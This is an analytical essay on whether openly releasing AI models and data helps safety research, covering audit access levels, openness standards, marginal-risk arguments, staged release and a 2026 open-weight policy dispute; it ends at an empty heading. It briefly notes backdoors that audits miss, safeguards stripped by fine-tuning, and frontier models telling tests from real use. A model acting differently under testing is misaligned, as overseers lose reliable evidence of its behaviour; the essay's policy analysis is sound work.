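# Open scientific collaboration on AI: whether it supports safety research, and how open-science consortia are organised

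## What open collaboration on AI means and how it could help safety

Open scientific collaboration on artificial intelligence (AI) means sharing models, data, code and results across organisations so that people outside the original team can check the work and build on it. It extends open science, in which researchers publish papers, data, code and materials for others to reuse. Universities, companies, volunteer groups and governments take part, some by publishing finished models and some by paying for joint projects.

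Many of them also expect a benefit for safety. AI safety research aims to find, measure, explain or reduce the ways AI systems cause harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by pursuing goals nobody intended. In October 2023 Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to François, Péran and colleagues (2025) in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a later meeting with the same hosts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, accept that open models help research but warn that a malicious user can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that nobody can recall the copies. That irreversibility matters in the 2026 public dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

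### Releasing, working in public and pooling

"Open" can describe three activities, which don't have to occur together. An organisation can release the product of its research. It can do the research in public, so that outsiders can watch and join in. Or several organisations can pool money, computing, data and labour in a consortium, a group with a common programme and agreed rules.

Teams that build open language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own) usually train a model with little outside help and then publish it, and other people adapt the result. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "develop-then-release" in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, for which they interviewed 17 developers from 14 such projects. Marin, a newer project, instead makes its whole research process public from the first day,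 with proposals and code review on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code.

In the BigScience workshop, over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations built the language model BLOOM. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, and Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing models, coordinated the work. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) does not call BLOOM open, because its licence restricts what people may do with it. A consortium can also publish nothing. Rival firms can exchange test results under a confidentiality agreement, typically for pre-competitive research, which they can share because none of them sells the result. Open innovation, in which a firm develops technology with ideas from outside, does not require publication either.

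Evidence about one of these activities therefore does not necessarily apply to the others. Critics see a released model after the developer has made the main choices, whereas people who follow a project run in public can object earlier. Pooling mostly changes what a group has the resources to do.

### What each part of a model lets an outsider do

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training code adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts its training data well. The developer can share all, some or none of the weights, code and data.

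An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort auditing techniques by the access each one needs. With outputs alone, an auditor can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, or let a program search for damaging inputs by trial and error. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves. But nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant and may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. They also cannot study the model separately from any filter around it. A developer may also replace the model between tests, which is why Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding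 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call lasting access to the same version important for replication.

Some of these tests take much less work if the auditor can see the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the system then draws one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an auditor who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999 to the power 3,000 is about 0.05. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate that answer's probability directly, though this saves less work if the same dangerous content can be worded in many ways. Similarly, François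 and colleagues note that developers cannot compute average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful content above harmless content, for services that return no scores. Charnock and colleagues point out a drawback for the developer, which is that outsiders can use the probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture.

An outsider who has a model's weights can read its internal activity while it processes an input. They can also compute gradients, which show what small changes would push the output in a chosen direction, and fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues argue that gradients make the search for failures more efficient, and that fine-tuning can bring out harmful capabilities the model normally does not show. An attacker can also use fine-tuning to remove safeguards.

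However, auditors do not need a public release for this. Structured access gives chosen outsiders controlled use of a model or its internals without a general release. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. In practice, access has often been more limited. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

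Access to training data lets outsiders check whether a model has already seen the questions its developer tests it on. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, cite a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues of C4, a public corpus of web text that Google used to train its T5 model. The auditors found that the corpus contained test material and that its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Nobody could have established either fact with confidence from T5's weights alone.

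Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the process or change one step of it. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can compare them to see when a behaviour appeared, then look for the data or training stage behind it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists comparing weights in this way among the methods that require full internal access. Even a complete release lacks some of the evidence for investigating an accident, because the logs of what users asked and what the system did stay with whoever ran it. The label "grey-box" is ambiguous, since *AI Forensics* uses it for access to these logs, while Casper and Charnock use it for partial access to a model's internals.

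### Why most "open source" models are only open-weight

In ordinary software, "open source" means that people receive the code a programmer would edit, under a licence that lets them change and share it. An AI model has no single equivalent of that code. Its weights are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) puts it. Two standards are meant to settle what a developer has to publish.

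The Model Openness Framework separates completeness (which parts the developer publishes) from openness (whether the licences let anyone use, change and share those parts). White and colleagues list 17 components in three classes, and each class includes everything in the class below it. A release does not qualify for a class if any component the class requires has a restrictive licence, except that the training datasets may carry any licence or none.

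| Class | Components it adds |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, short descriptions of the model and its data; sample outputs are optional |
| II, Open Tooling | Code for training and testing, code for running the model, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries |
| I, Open Science | Detailed research paper, training datasets, code that prepares the data, intermediate checkpoints; extra metadata is optional |

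The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. So that they can exercise those freedoms, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

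That last requirement does not oblige developers to release all their data. A developer must share what it legally can, say where to get the rest, and describe in detail any data it cannot share. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends this in its questions and answers with a medical example, in which a hospital could use the description to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients. Critics hold that reproduction and security checks need all the data, and the Initiative replies that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The critics have a point about safety work, because nobody can search withheld records for test questions or private information with only a description. The term "fully open model" is best kept for a model whose developer releases the training data and training code as well as the weights.

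Most models that people call open source meet neither standard. When the Initiative tested its definition, volunteers found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not because they had missing parts, unsuitable licences or both. Islam and Zaman checked the documents behind 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about training. All 14 fully open releases met the criteria for training code and for data that others could replicate, and none of the 27 open-weight releases met either. They acknowledge that this split is partly circular, because they used the same materials to sort the models into groups. A more informative result is that none of the fully open releases met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests.

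Developers stop at releasing weights for several reasons. The law may let a company train on text that it cannot redistribute. Details of data and training are also trade secrets, and a company can attract outside users without disclosing them. Linåker and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explaining that the company released its Llama models to build an ecosystem around them. Confusion over licences also helps the loose use of "open source" persist, and White and colleagues use the term "openwashing" for the practice of promoting models as open source when they lack the openness that implies.

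*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a period of small models that mostly classified or indexed text, so part of the fall reflects a change in what people download. But individual developers have also become less open. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, scored 6 out of 24 for three successive entries in Islam and Zaman's audit, then 5, 4 and 3. This fits the argument in *When Openness Fails* (2025) that openness changes over time and needs monitoring.

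### Three routes from openness to safety

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists a dozen or more reasons for openness. Several, such as cheaper procurement and independence from a single vendor, have little to do with safety. The reasons that do concern safety are mostly scrutiny, reproducibility and participation. François and colleagues assert similar benefits, but their proceedings record the views of some 45 invited participants and do not test them. To be tested, each benefit has to be stated as a claim that could turn out false.

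One argument for openness is that outsiders with more of a model's parts find more of its faults, which developers or users then fix before attackers exploit them. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), for example, audits two openly released models, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M, which approximate the calculation that decides how much each power station on a grid should produce. The auditors described the same grid in different but equivalent ways and found that the predictions changed with the description. They could build an untrained version of a model from the released code, and run the trained version using the weights and exact data-preparation rules. By comparing the two, they could tell whether training had reduced or amplified the fault.

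They attribute the findings to the openness of the releases. They also propose that closed developers run the same checks internally and publish the results in a shared format, so this example is better evidence for access than for public release. The argument for public release would be stronger if faults were found and fixed at a higher rate in released models than in closed ones that received the same testing effort. It would be weaker if nobody examined the released models, or if attackers exploited the faults first. Bengio and colleagues judge that wider release makes discovery of harmful flaws more likely, "though this is not guaranteed".

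The argument for reproducibility is that when developers publish enough for others to repeat a result, other teams will repeat it and correct false results about safety. *Instella* (2025) describes a family of 3-billion-parameter language models whose developers published the weights, data recipes, preparation scripts, training settings and evaluation pipelines. Another laboratory can cheaply rerun the published evaluations on the same weights, but retraining the model is far more expensive. The Open Source Initiative also acknowledges that even a system's creators struggle to replicate training reliably.

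The claim that open collaboration helps safety would gain support if researchers independently repeated safety experiments and confirmed or overturned the results, and it would be weakened if nobody reran the complete packages. However, according to *Instella*, earlier fully open models of this size trailed the best open-weight ones by a considerable margin, so a finding that researchers can repeat on a fully open model may not hold for the more capable models that cause most concern.

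Wider participation could improve safety because people from more countries, languages and professions notice harms that a narrow team would miss, and improve the system as a result. BigScience is the obvious example, but its count of 1,000 contributors measures how many people joined and is not direct evidence about harm. Better evidence would trace a specific problem from the contributor who raised it to a change in the model, and show that a smaller team had overlooked it. The claim would be weaker if outsiders joined only after the main decisions were made, or had no power to change them. Linåker and colleagues cite research in which users on Hugging Face gather around a new model, ask for help or documentation, and soon move on to the next. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) treats who can take part, and on what terms, as a condition of responsible openness, and François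 and colleagues admit that the communities most affected by AI harms still have too few ways to contribute.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out when sharing should help, for instance when defenders can act on a disclosed flaw faster than attackers. They can also use it to find hidden assumptions in slogans for or against openness. But they cannot determine the size of the effects from theory alone, so when two sound arguments point in opposite directions, they cannot tell which effect is larger.

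Experiments give the strongest evidence of cause. If researchers assign access at random, or an accident of law or timing makes it nearly random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to access. These studies tend to be narrow and short, and many concern fields other than AI, where sharing materials may not carry a comparable risk of misuse.

Observational studies examine released software and models in actual use, on a larger scale than experiments can. But they are prone to selection bias. Developers who publish their work may already be more careful, or may hold back models they consider dangerous, so a raw comparison of open and closed systems mixes the effect of release with the reasons for it. Flaws in closed systems may also go unreported, which would make open systems look worse by comparison.

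Counts and surveys show how common a practice is and who takes part. Longpre and colleagues cover 851,000 models in this way, but people may download a model without examining it, and a published dataset may go unused. Surveys also record motives and opinions, though the people who choose to reply may not be representative.

Researchers can use case studies to trace a mechanism from start to finish, including the bargaining over money and control that a count leaves out. They can ask why members joined, what they withheld and what happened when they disagreed. But writers usually pick cases that survived long enough to become known, and there is rarely a closed version of the same project to compare them with.

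## Theory: when openness should make AI safer and when it should not

People who argue that openness makes AI safer draw on older ideas about science and software. Critics mostly accept that those ideas hold in their original fields, but the two sides disagree about whether the ideas apply to a model that anyone can modify and that cannot be recalled.

### The case for openness

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought scientists shared: they treat findings as belonging to the whole community, judge claims on their merits regardless of who makes them, put the advance of knowledge ahead of private gain, and practise organised scepticism, withholding belief until others have tested the evidence. Others cannot test secret evidence, so on this view a company's claim that its own model is safe deserves little trust until outsiders can examine the model. But Merton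 was writing about findings, and a model's weights are a working tool as well as evidence. A developer who publishes them so that sceptics can examine the model also gives the tool to everyone else.

In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why researchers disclose their findings. University scientists have a reason to disclose quickly because they earn their reputation by publishing first, whereas firms earn money from knowledge their rivals lack and so have a reason to withhold it. This fits the practice of releasing a model's weights while keeping its training data and code secret. The same reasoning suggests that open science will produce too few checks of old results, because credit for being first rewards new results far more, and because everyone benefits from a check no matter who pays for it, which gives each researcher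 a reason to leave it to others.

The best-known argument for openness in software comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a late-1990s essay by the programmer Eric Raymond. He argued that if enough people read and run a program, somebody will find each bug easy to spot and somebody, perhaps a different person, will find it easy to fix. This assumes that readers can understand what they are reading and that a fix is a small edit that users will install. Source code usually meets both conditions, but model weights usually meet neither, because nobody can read them like a program and a developer often has to train the model further to change how it behaves.

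The Columbia Convening, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University funded and hosted in San Francisco in November 2024, adapted these arguments to AI. François and colleagues concluded from it that openness can improve safety by enabling independent scrutiny, decentralised mitigation and culturally plural oversight. Scrutiny includes research on a model's internals, for which they cite Gemma Scope, a public set of tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Decentralised mitigation means that application developers choose and adapt their own safeguards, which a provider's unexpected update cannot disrupt. Plural oversight means that people from different cultures and languages help decide what counts as harm.

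They support the argument with a precedent from cybersecurity. Two officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had written that security specialists generally think publishing defensive tools does more good than harm, since attackers often get hold of such tools anyway. François and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of decentralisation. Closed models offered as a service mostly come with some filters built in, while developers who use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often do not work together. Some of François's co-authors work for Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which have a stake in open models, though one works for Google DeepMind and several are academics.

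### A small model of scrutiny

A hypothetical example shows how much adding reviewers can raise the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a model has a flaw that each reviewer finds with probability 0.02, independently of the others. All N reviewers miss it with probability 0.98^N, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − 0.98^N. That probability is 9.6% with five reviewers and 86.7% with a hundred.

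Now suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they all speak the same language or use the same test questions. The group's chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw is 0.7 × (1 − 0.98^N), which is 6.7% for five reviewers and 60.7% for a hundred. Adding more reviewers of this kind can never raise it above 70%.

Recruiting a different kind of reviewer raises that ceiling. If two groups are each blind to 30% of flaws and their blind spots are unrelated, only 9% of flaws (0.3 × 0.3) are invisible to both.

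| Reviewers | No blind spots | One group, blind to 30% of flaws | Two groups with unrelated blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% (three and two) |
| 100 | 86.7% | 60.7% | 69.2% (fifty each) |
| 200 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 84.6% (a hundred each) |

A hundred reviewers from two groups do slightly better than two hundred from one group. With only five reviewers, the mix makes almost no difference, because they miss most of the flaws they could see. This partly supports the Convening's case for plural oversight, provided that many people take part and the newcomers notice different things. If both groups learned the same methods from the same papers, their blind spots overlap and most of the gain disappears.

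Giving reviewers more access also helps. If access to a model's internals doubled each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw to 0.04, fifty reviewers would find it 87.0% of the time when there are no blind spots, about as often as a hundred without that access. A developer could therefore make up for having fewer reviewers by giving them more access, although the developer would also be choosing the reviewers.

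Attackers search for flaws as well. Suppose ten attackers and a hundred reviewers examine the same model, everyone is equally skilled, and each flaw is eventually found. A reviewer finds any given flaw first with probability 100/110, or 91%. But if there are twenty such flaws, the chance that reviewers find all of them first is 0.91 to the power 20, or about 15%. If an attacker needs only one flaw, reviewers may fail to protect the model even when they far outnumber attackers. The result would change if finding one flaw helped reviewers find others like it, or if most flaws were harmless, but neither can be established by theory alone.

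### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if somebody can fix it and the fix reaches the copies in use. Suppose, again for illustration, that developers can repair half the flaws they hear about, and that 60% of the people running an open-weight model install the new version. With a hundred reviewers from one group, the chance that a flaw is found and repaired for a given user is 0.607 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18%. For a closed model with five reviewers, the chance is only 0.067 × 0.5, or 3%, even though the developer can update every user at once. On these numbers, openness gives users much better protection, despite the copies that nobody updates. But if the closed developer gave a hundred outsiders access, the chance for its users would rise to 30%.

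This comparison works for accidents, because people who run a model for honest purposes generally want it to work properly. It fails for misuse because malicious users have an incentive not to adopt safety improvements, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. If the flaw is a way around a safeguard, the share of attackers who install the fix is close to zero. That share is the third number in the calculation, so the product is also close to zero.

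Even honest users may undo a repair without meaning to. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. They also warn that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the applications built on it, so many of them can fail in the same way.

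Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, but defenders can still respond to a flaw in it by acting outside the model. If the model is good at breaking into a widely used program, the program's maintainers can patch it. If the model can help design a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. Finding the flaw early gives these defenders more time. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can act compared with an attacker, which differs greatly between a software patch and a vaccine.

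### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe gave a general account of this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication helps attackers less if they already have the knowledge, would soon get it anyway, or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if they will work on a solution, a solution exists, and it spreads easily. Disclosure often works well for software flaws because a patch usually exists and vendors can send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same holds for AI, because some misuse of AI exploits people and institutions, which cannot be fixed with a patch.

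Seger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the most capable models. They grant that publishing traditional software has helped defenders more than attackers, but give four reasons to expect less of this benefit from publishing these models. First, attackers with the weights can remove safeguards and may also add dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. Second, attackers learn of exploits they could not easily have found otherwise. Third, safety flaws take a lot of time and money to study and often have no straightforward fix. Fourth, it is harder to ensure that improvements reach everyone who has built on the model.

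These reasons apply mainly to model weights. They are weaker for a paper that describes a flaw or for a set of test questions, and they barely apply to a report that a model failed a safety test. Seger and colleagues limited their conclusion to "some highly capable foundation models" and said in 2023 that existing models arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks.

Nick Bostrom raised a different objection in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but worried about its effect on competition as AI became more powerful. If the leading developers publish their science and code, rivals catch up and the leader has less time to spare. A developer with a two-month lead cannot spend six months on safety and stay ahead, as it could with a year's lead. Bostrom worried that it might then become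 impossible for a developer to win the race while using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lead would be expected to narrow if Bostrom's argument is right, but the narrowing could also come from rivals' own research or from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Closed developers also race each other. Bostrom's objection doesn't apply to every kind of openness either, since he considered openness about safety methods and developers' goals plausibly beneficial.

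Sharing safety methods can still speed up the race if those methods also make models more capable or more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the usual example. Researchers developed it partly to make systems do what people intend, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. The problem is more direct in cybersecurity, where a model's ability to find flaws helps both defenders and attackers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI specifically trained its model GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

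Taken to its limit, the worry that safety research also advances AI capability would rule out almost all safety research, including research that companies do in private and then use in their products. It is more useful to ask how much a particular piece of work would add to capability. A record of accidents adds little and a training method may add a lot, so there is a stronger case for publishing the record promptly.

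### Marginal risk

The main reply to the critics is that they often count every harm an open model could contribute to, including harm that people could cause without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that analysts should instead assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. To estimate it, an analyst specifies the threat, establishes the existing levels of risk and defence, looks for evidence of what the open model adds, assesses how hard the added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. They found that most of the studies they reviewed had not done enough of this to show a marginal risk.

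It is fair to ask how much risk a model adds beyond what is already available, because a model that explains how to make a poison adds little if a library book explains it equally well. Tse and colleagues agree, but note that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. They cite work that does, in which researchers deliberately trained open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with other open and closed models.

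The marginal risk of releasing an open model should be measured against what an attacker can obtain from closed models in practice, including by tricking them. That may be much less than what the closed models are capable of, because their providers can screen requests and shut accounts. An open model can therefore add risk even when an equally capable closed model already exists. If closed models are easy to trick, however, the marginal risk of an open release is small.

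Each release also becomes part of the baseline, so the next developer can compare its own release with a riskier world and again find only a small addition. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5%, the total would rise by about 63%, even though every developer could truthfully say that it had added little. Tse and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

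Tse and colleagues also propose setting the threshold for a release according to the setting in which people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what the weights make possible, and how well society can withstand the damage. For an open-weight model, the developer has to judge what a well-resourced team could extract by fine-tuning, because that team could remove the safeguards and publish the result for people with no skills. An ability should therefore count as dangerous at a lower measured level in an open model than in a closed one. However, they give no numbers for any of the four factors and ask for a "holistic judgment", so two honest developers could apply the method to the same model and disagree.

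Supporters of the marginal-risk approach and supporters of caution also differ over who should produce the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show an added risk before governments restrict open models. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risk before they release. This difference matters most when evidence is thin, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but an open release cannot be reversed.

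Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would enable some serious harm, and that waiting for tests forgoes 2 units of benefit. If the tests would reveal the danger, waiting is worthwhile whenever the harm exceeds 20 units, because 10% of 20 is 2. If they would reveal it only half the time, the harm has to exceed 40. Waiting therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is catastrophic and the tests are reliable, and much less sense for ordinary models. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, which may make tests less reliable.

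### Structured access and staged release

Seger and colleagues think there are options between full release and secrecy. They identify three main benefits that people expect from open models: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider distribution of control. They then ask how else to obtain each one. A developer can give researchers and auditors structured access, arrange secure collaborations, release a model in stages, or let the wider public take part in decisions about it. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that these alternatives also have shortcomings.

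Structured access seems to work best as a substitute for open release when the goal is outside evaluation. In the arithmetic above, a closed developer that admitted a hundred reviewers and could update every user did better than an open release with the same number of reviewers. But the developer chooses the reviewers, and may pick people who share its blind spots or who will not embarrass it. It can also withdraw their access. An independent body that selected the reviewers and guaranteed their access would reduce both problems.

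A closed provider's safeguards can also hinder defenders. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the guardrails of advanced closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. A provider could prevent this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but that only helps those who applied before the emergency.

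The alternatives are least convincing as a way to distribute control, since the developer keeps control. By October 2026 Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, had told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). That argument is as much about politics as safety. Someone can believe that structured access gives better scrutiny per unit of risk and still prefer open models because they distrust the companies that would grant access.

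Staged release combines the approaches. In August 2026 Z.AI at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights under a permissive licence after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners. Baptista and Chen list several protections that Z.AI said it had added, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Such systems run on the developer's service, and people who download the weights can leave them out. So the delay gave the partners time to find and patch flaws in their own software, but it did not restrain anyone who downloaded the model afterwards.

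### Who is responsible for a hazard

People may look less carefully at a model when they know that many others can look at it too. Calculations that treat each reviewer's effort as fixed leave this out. If two hundred reviewers each make half the effort, so that each finds a flaw with probability 0.01, together they find it 86.6% of the time, no more often than a hundred reviewers at full effort. Openness lets more people notice a hazard, but it does not make any of them responsible for looking for it or fixing it.

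System safety engineers, whose field developed around complex machines such as aircraft, treat safety as a property of the whole system of people, equipment and rules. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) applies this to AI by distinguishing between the properties of a release, the actions it allows and the effects people hope for. For instance, a licence may permit anyone to modify a model even though most people cannot afford the computing power needed. Developers and users may also have different ideas of what a release allows, and there may be no channel for reporting errors. Paris and Rismani focus mainly on whether openness delivers autonomy and transparency, but the same reasoning applies to safety. A flaw report needs a recipient with the authority and money to act on it, and somebody has to check that the action worked.

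Someone who finds a problem in a closed model can report it to the provider, though the provider may ignore the report. With an open-weight model, the responsibility for handling reports may fall to the original developer, a company that fine-tuned a copy, the platform that hosts it or the firm that put it into a product. Tse and colleagues argue that each of these needs its own internal procedures, because the developer's controls are not passed on with the weights. They point out that under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal "provider" only once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They acknowledge that it is still unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

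Hosting platforms are probably the most practical parties to take on some of this responsibility, since many people get models through them. A platform could check its larger users and remove dangerous variants, but it could not control copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

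### The dispute of July to November 2026

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the performance of the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of using distillation to steal American research.

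Twenty-five companies and groups published a letter on 24 July urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that, as leading sellers of closed models, they would gain most from restrictions. OpenAI and Google soon signed. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 250 organisations.

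Most of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership. On safety, its signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that a broad community can find flaws and develop safeguards, and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms. The point about single points of failure is sound but incomplete, because a popular open-weight model can also spread one flaw to thousands of products. The claim about the broad community depends on conditions the signatories do not discuss, such as whether its members examine the models and whether anyone installs the fixes.

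Many signatories would profit from wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power, and smaller signatories build products on models they do not have to pay for. But commercial interest does not explain every signature. OpenAI and Google signed although they earn money from closed models, and Amazon signed although it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

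Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, a risk that hardly depends on whether the weights are public. He asked for restrictions on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

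Amodei's disagreement with the letter on safety was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. He denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a solution may exist but spread slowly. This does not show that openness favours attackers in cybersecurity, where patches can spread within days. Amodei wanted to settle such questions case by case, through testing.

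Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since it sells access to closed models that cheaper open ones could replace. Amodei wrote that protection from competition had never been his goal, but his proposals on chips and distillation, whatever their security merits, would slow some of his company's competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. It is hard to infer a company's motives from its signature on the letter. Three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

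His warning followed the launch of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report in late September arguing that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Tse and colleagues used the same release as an example of good practice in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. Tse and colleagues do not disclose GLM-5.3's zone or what the security partners found, so outsiders cannot check the judgement that the model was safe to publish.

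Three of the framework's eight listed contributors work for Z.AI, which has an obvious interest in a standard that its own release meets. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, while Baptista and Chen describe it as a consultancy. One of its researchers, Gabriel Wagner, had praised Z.AI's delay in comments to reporters in August, and he is thanked in the framework for feedback. Even so, the framework contains several admissions against Z.AI's interest, including that current safeguards typically fail once someone tampers with the weights. It leaves out risks from loss of control, where an AI system acts beyond human direction, which is a large omission for readers who consider those risks the most serious. The reason given is that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse.

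By then others were using the same facts to argue for the opposite policy. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepted that developers lose control of open weights once they release them, but concluded that the United States should spend tens of billions of dollars on safer open-weight models, because an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones. His proposal depends on researchers finding safeguards that survive tampering. The most promising method that Tse and colleagues describe is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never learned. However, a user can still supply that material to the finished model.

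In November Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, was quoted as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation replied at the Web Summit in Lisbon that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. The developer of an open-weight model does, by definition, lose some controls, but whether total risk rises also depends on what defenders gain. Gilbert added that businesses must invest in maintainers and make sure someone deals with the vulnerabilities. This is reasonable advice for a company that wants a secure product, but it doesn't apply to a user who wants the model to stay unsafe.

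## Experiments on sharing results, materials and model access

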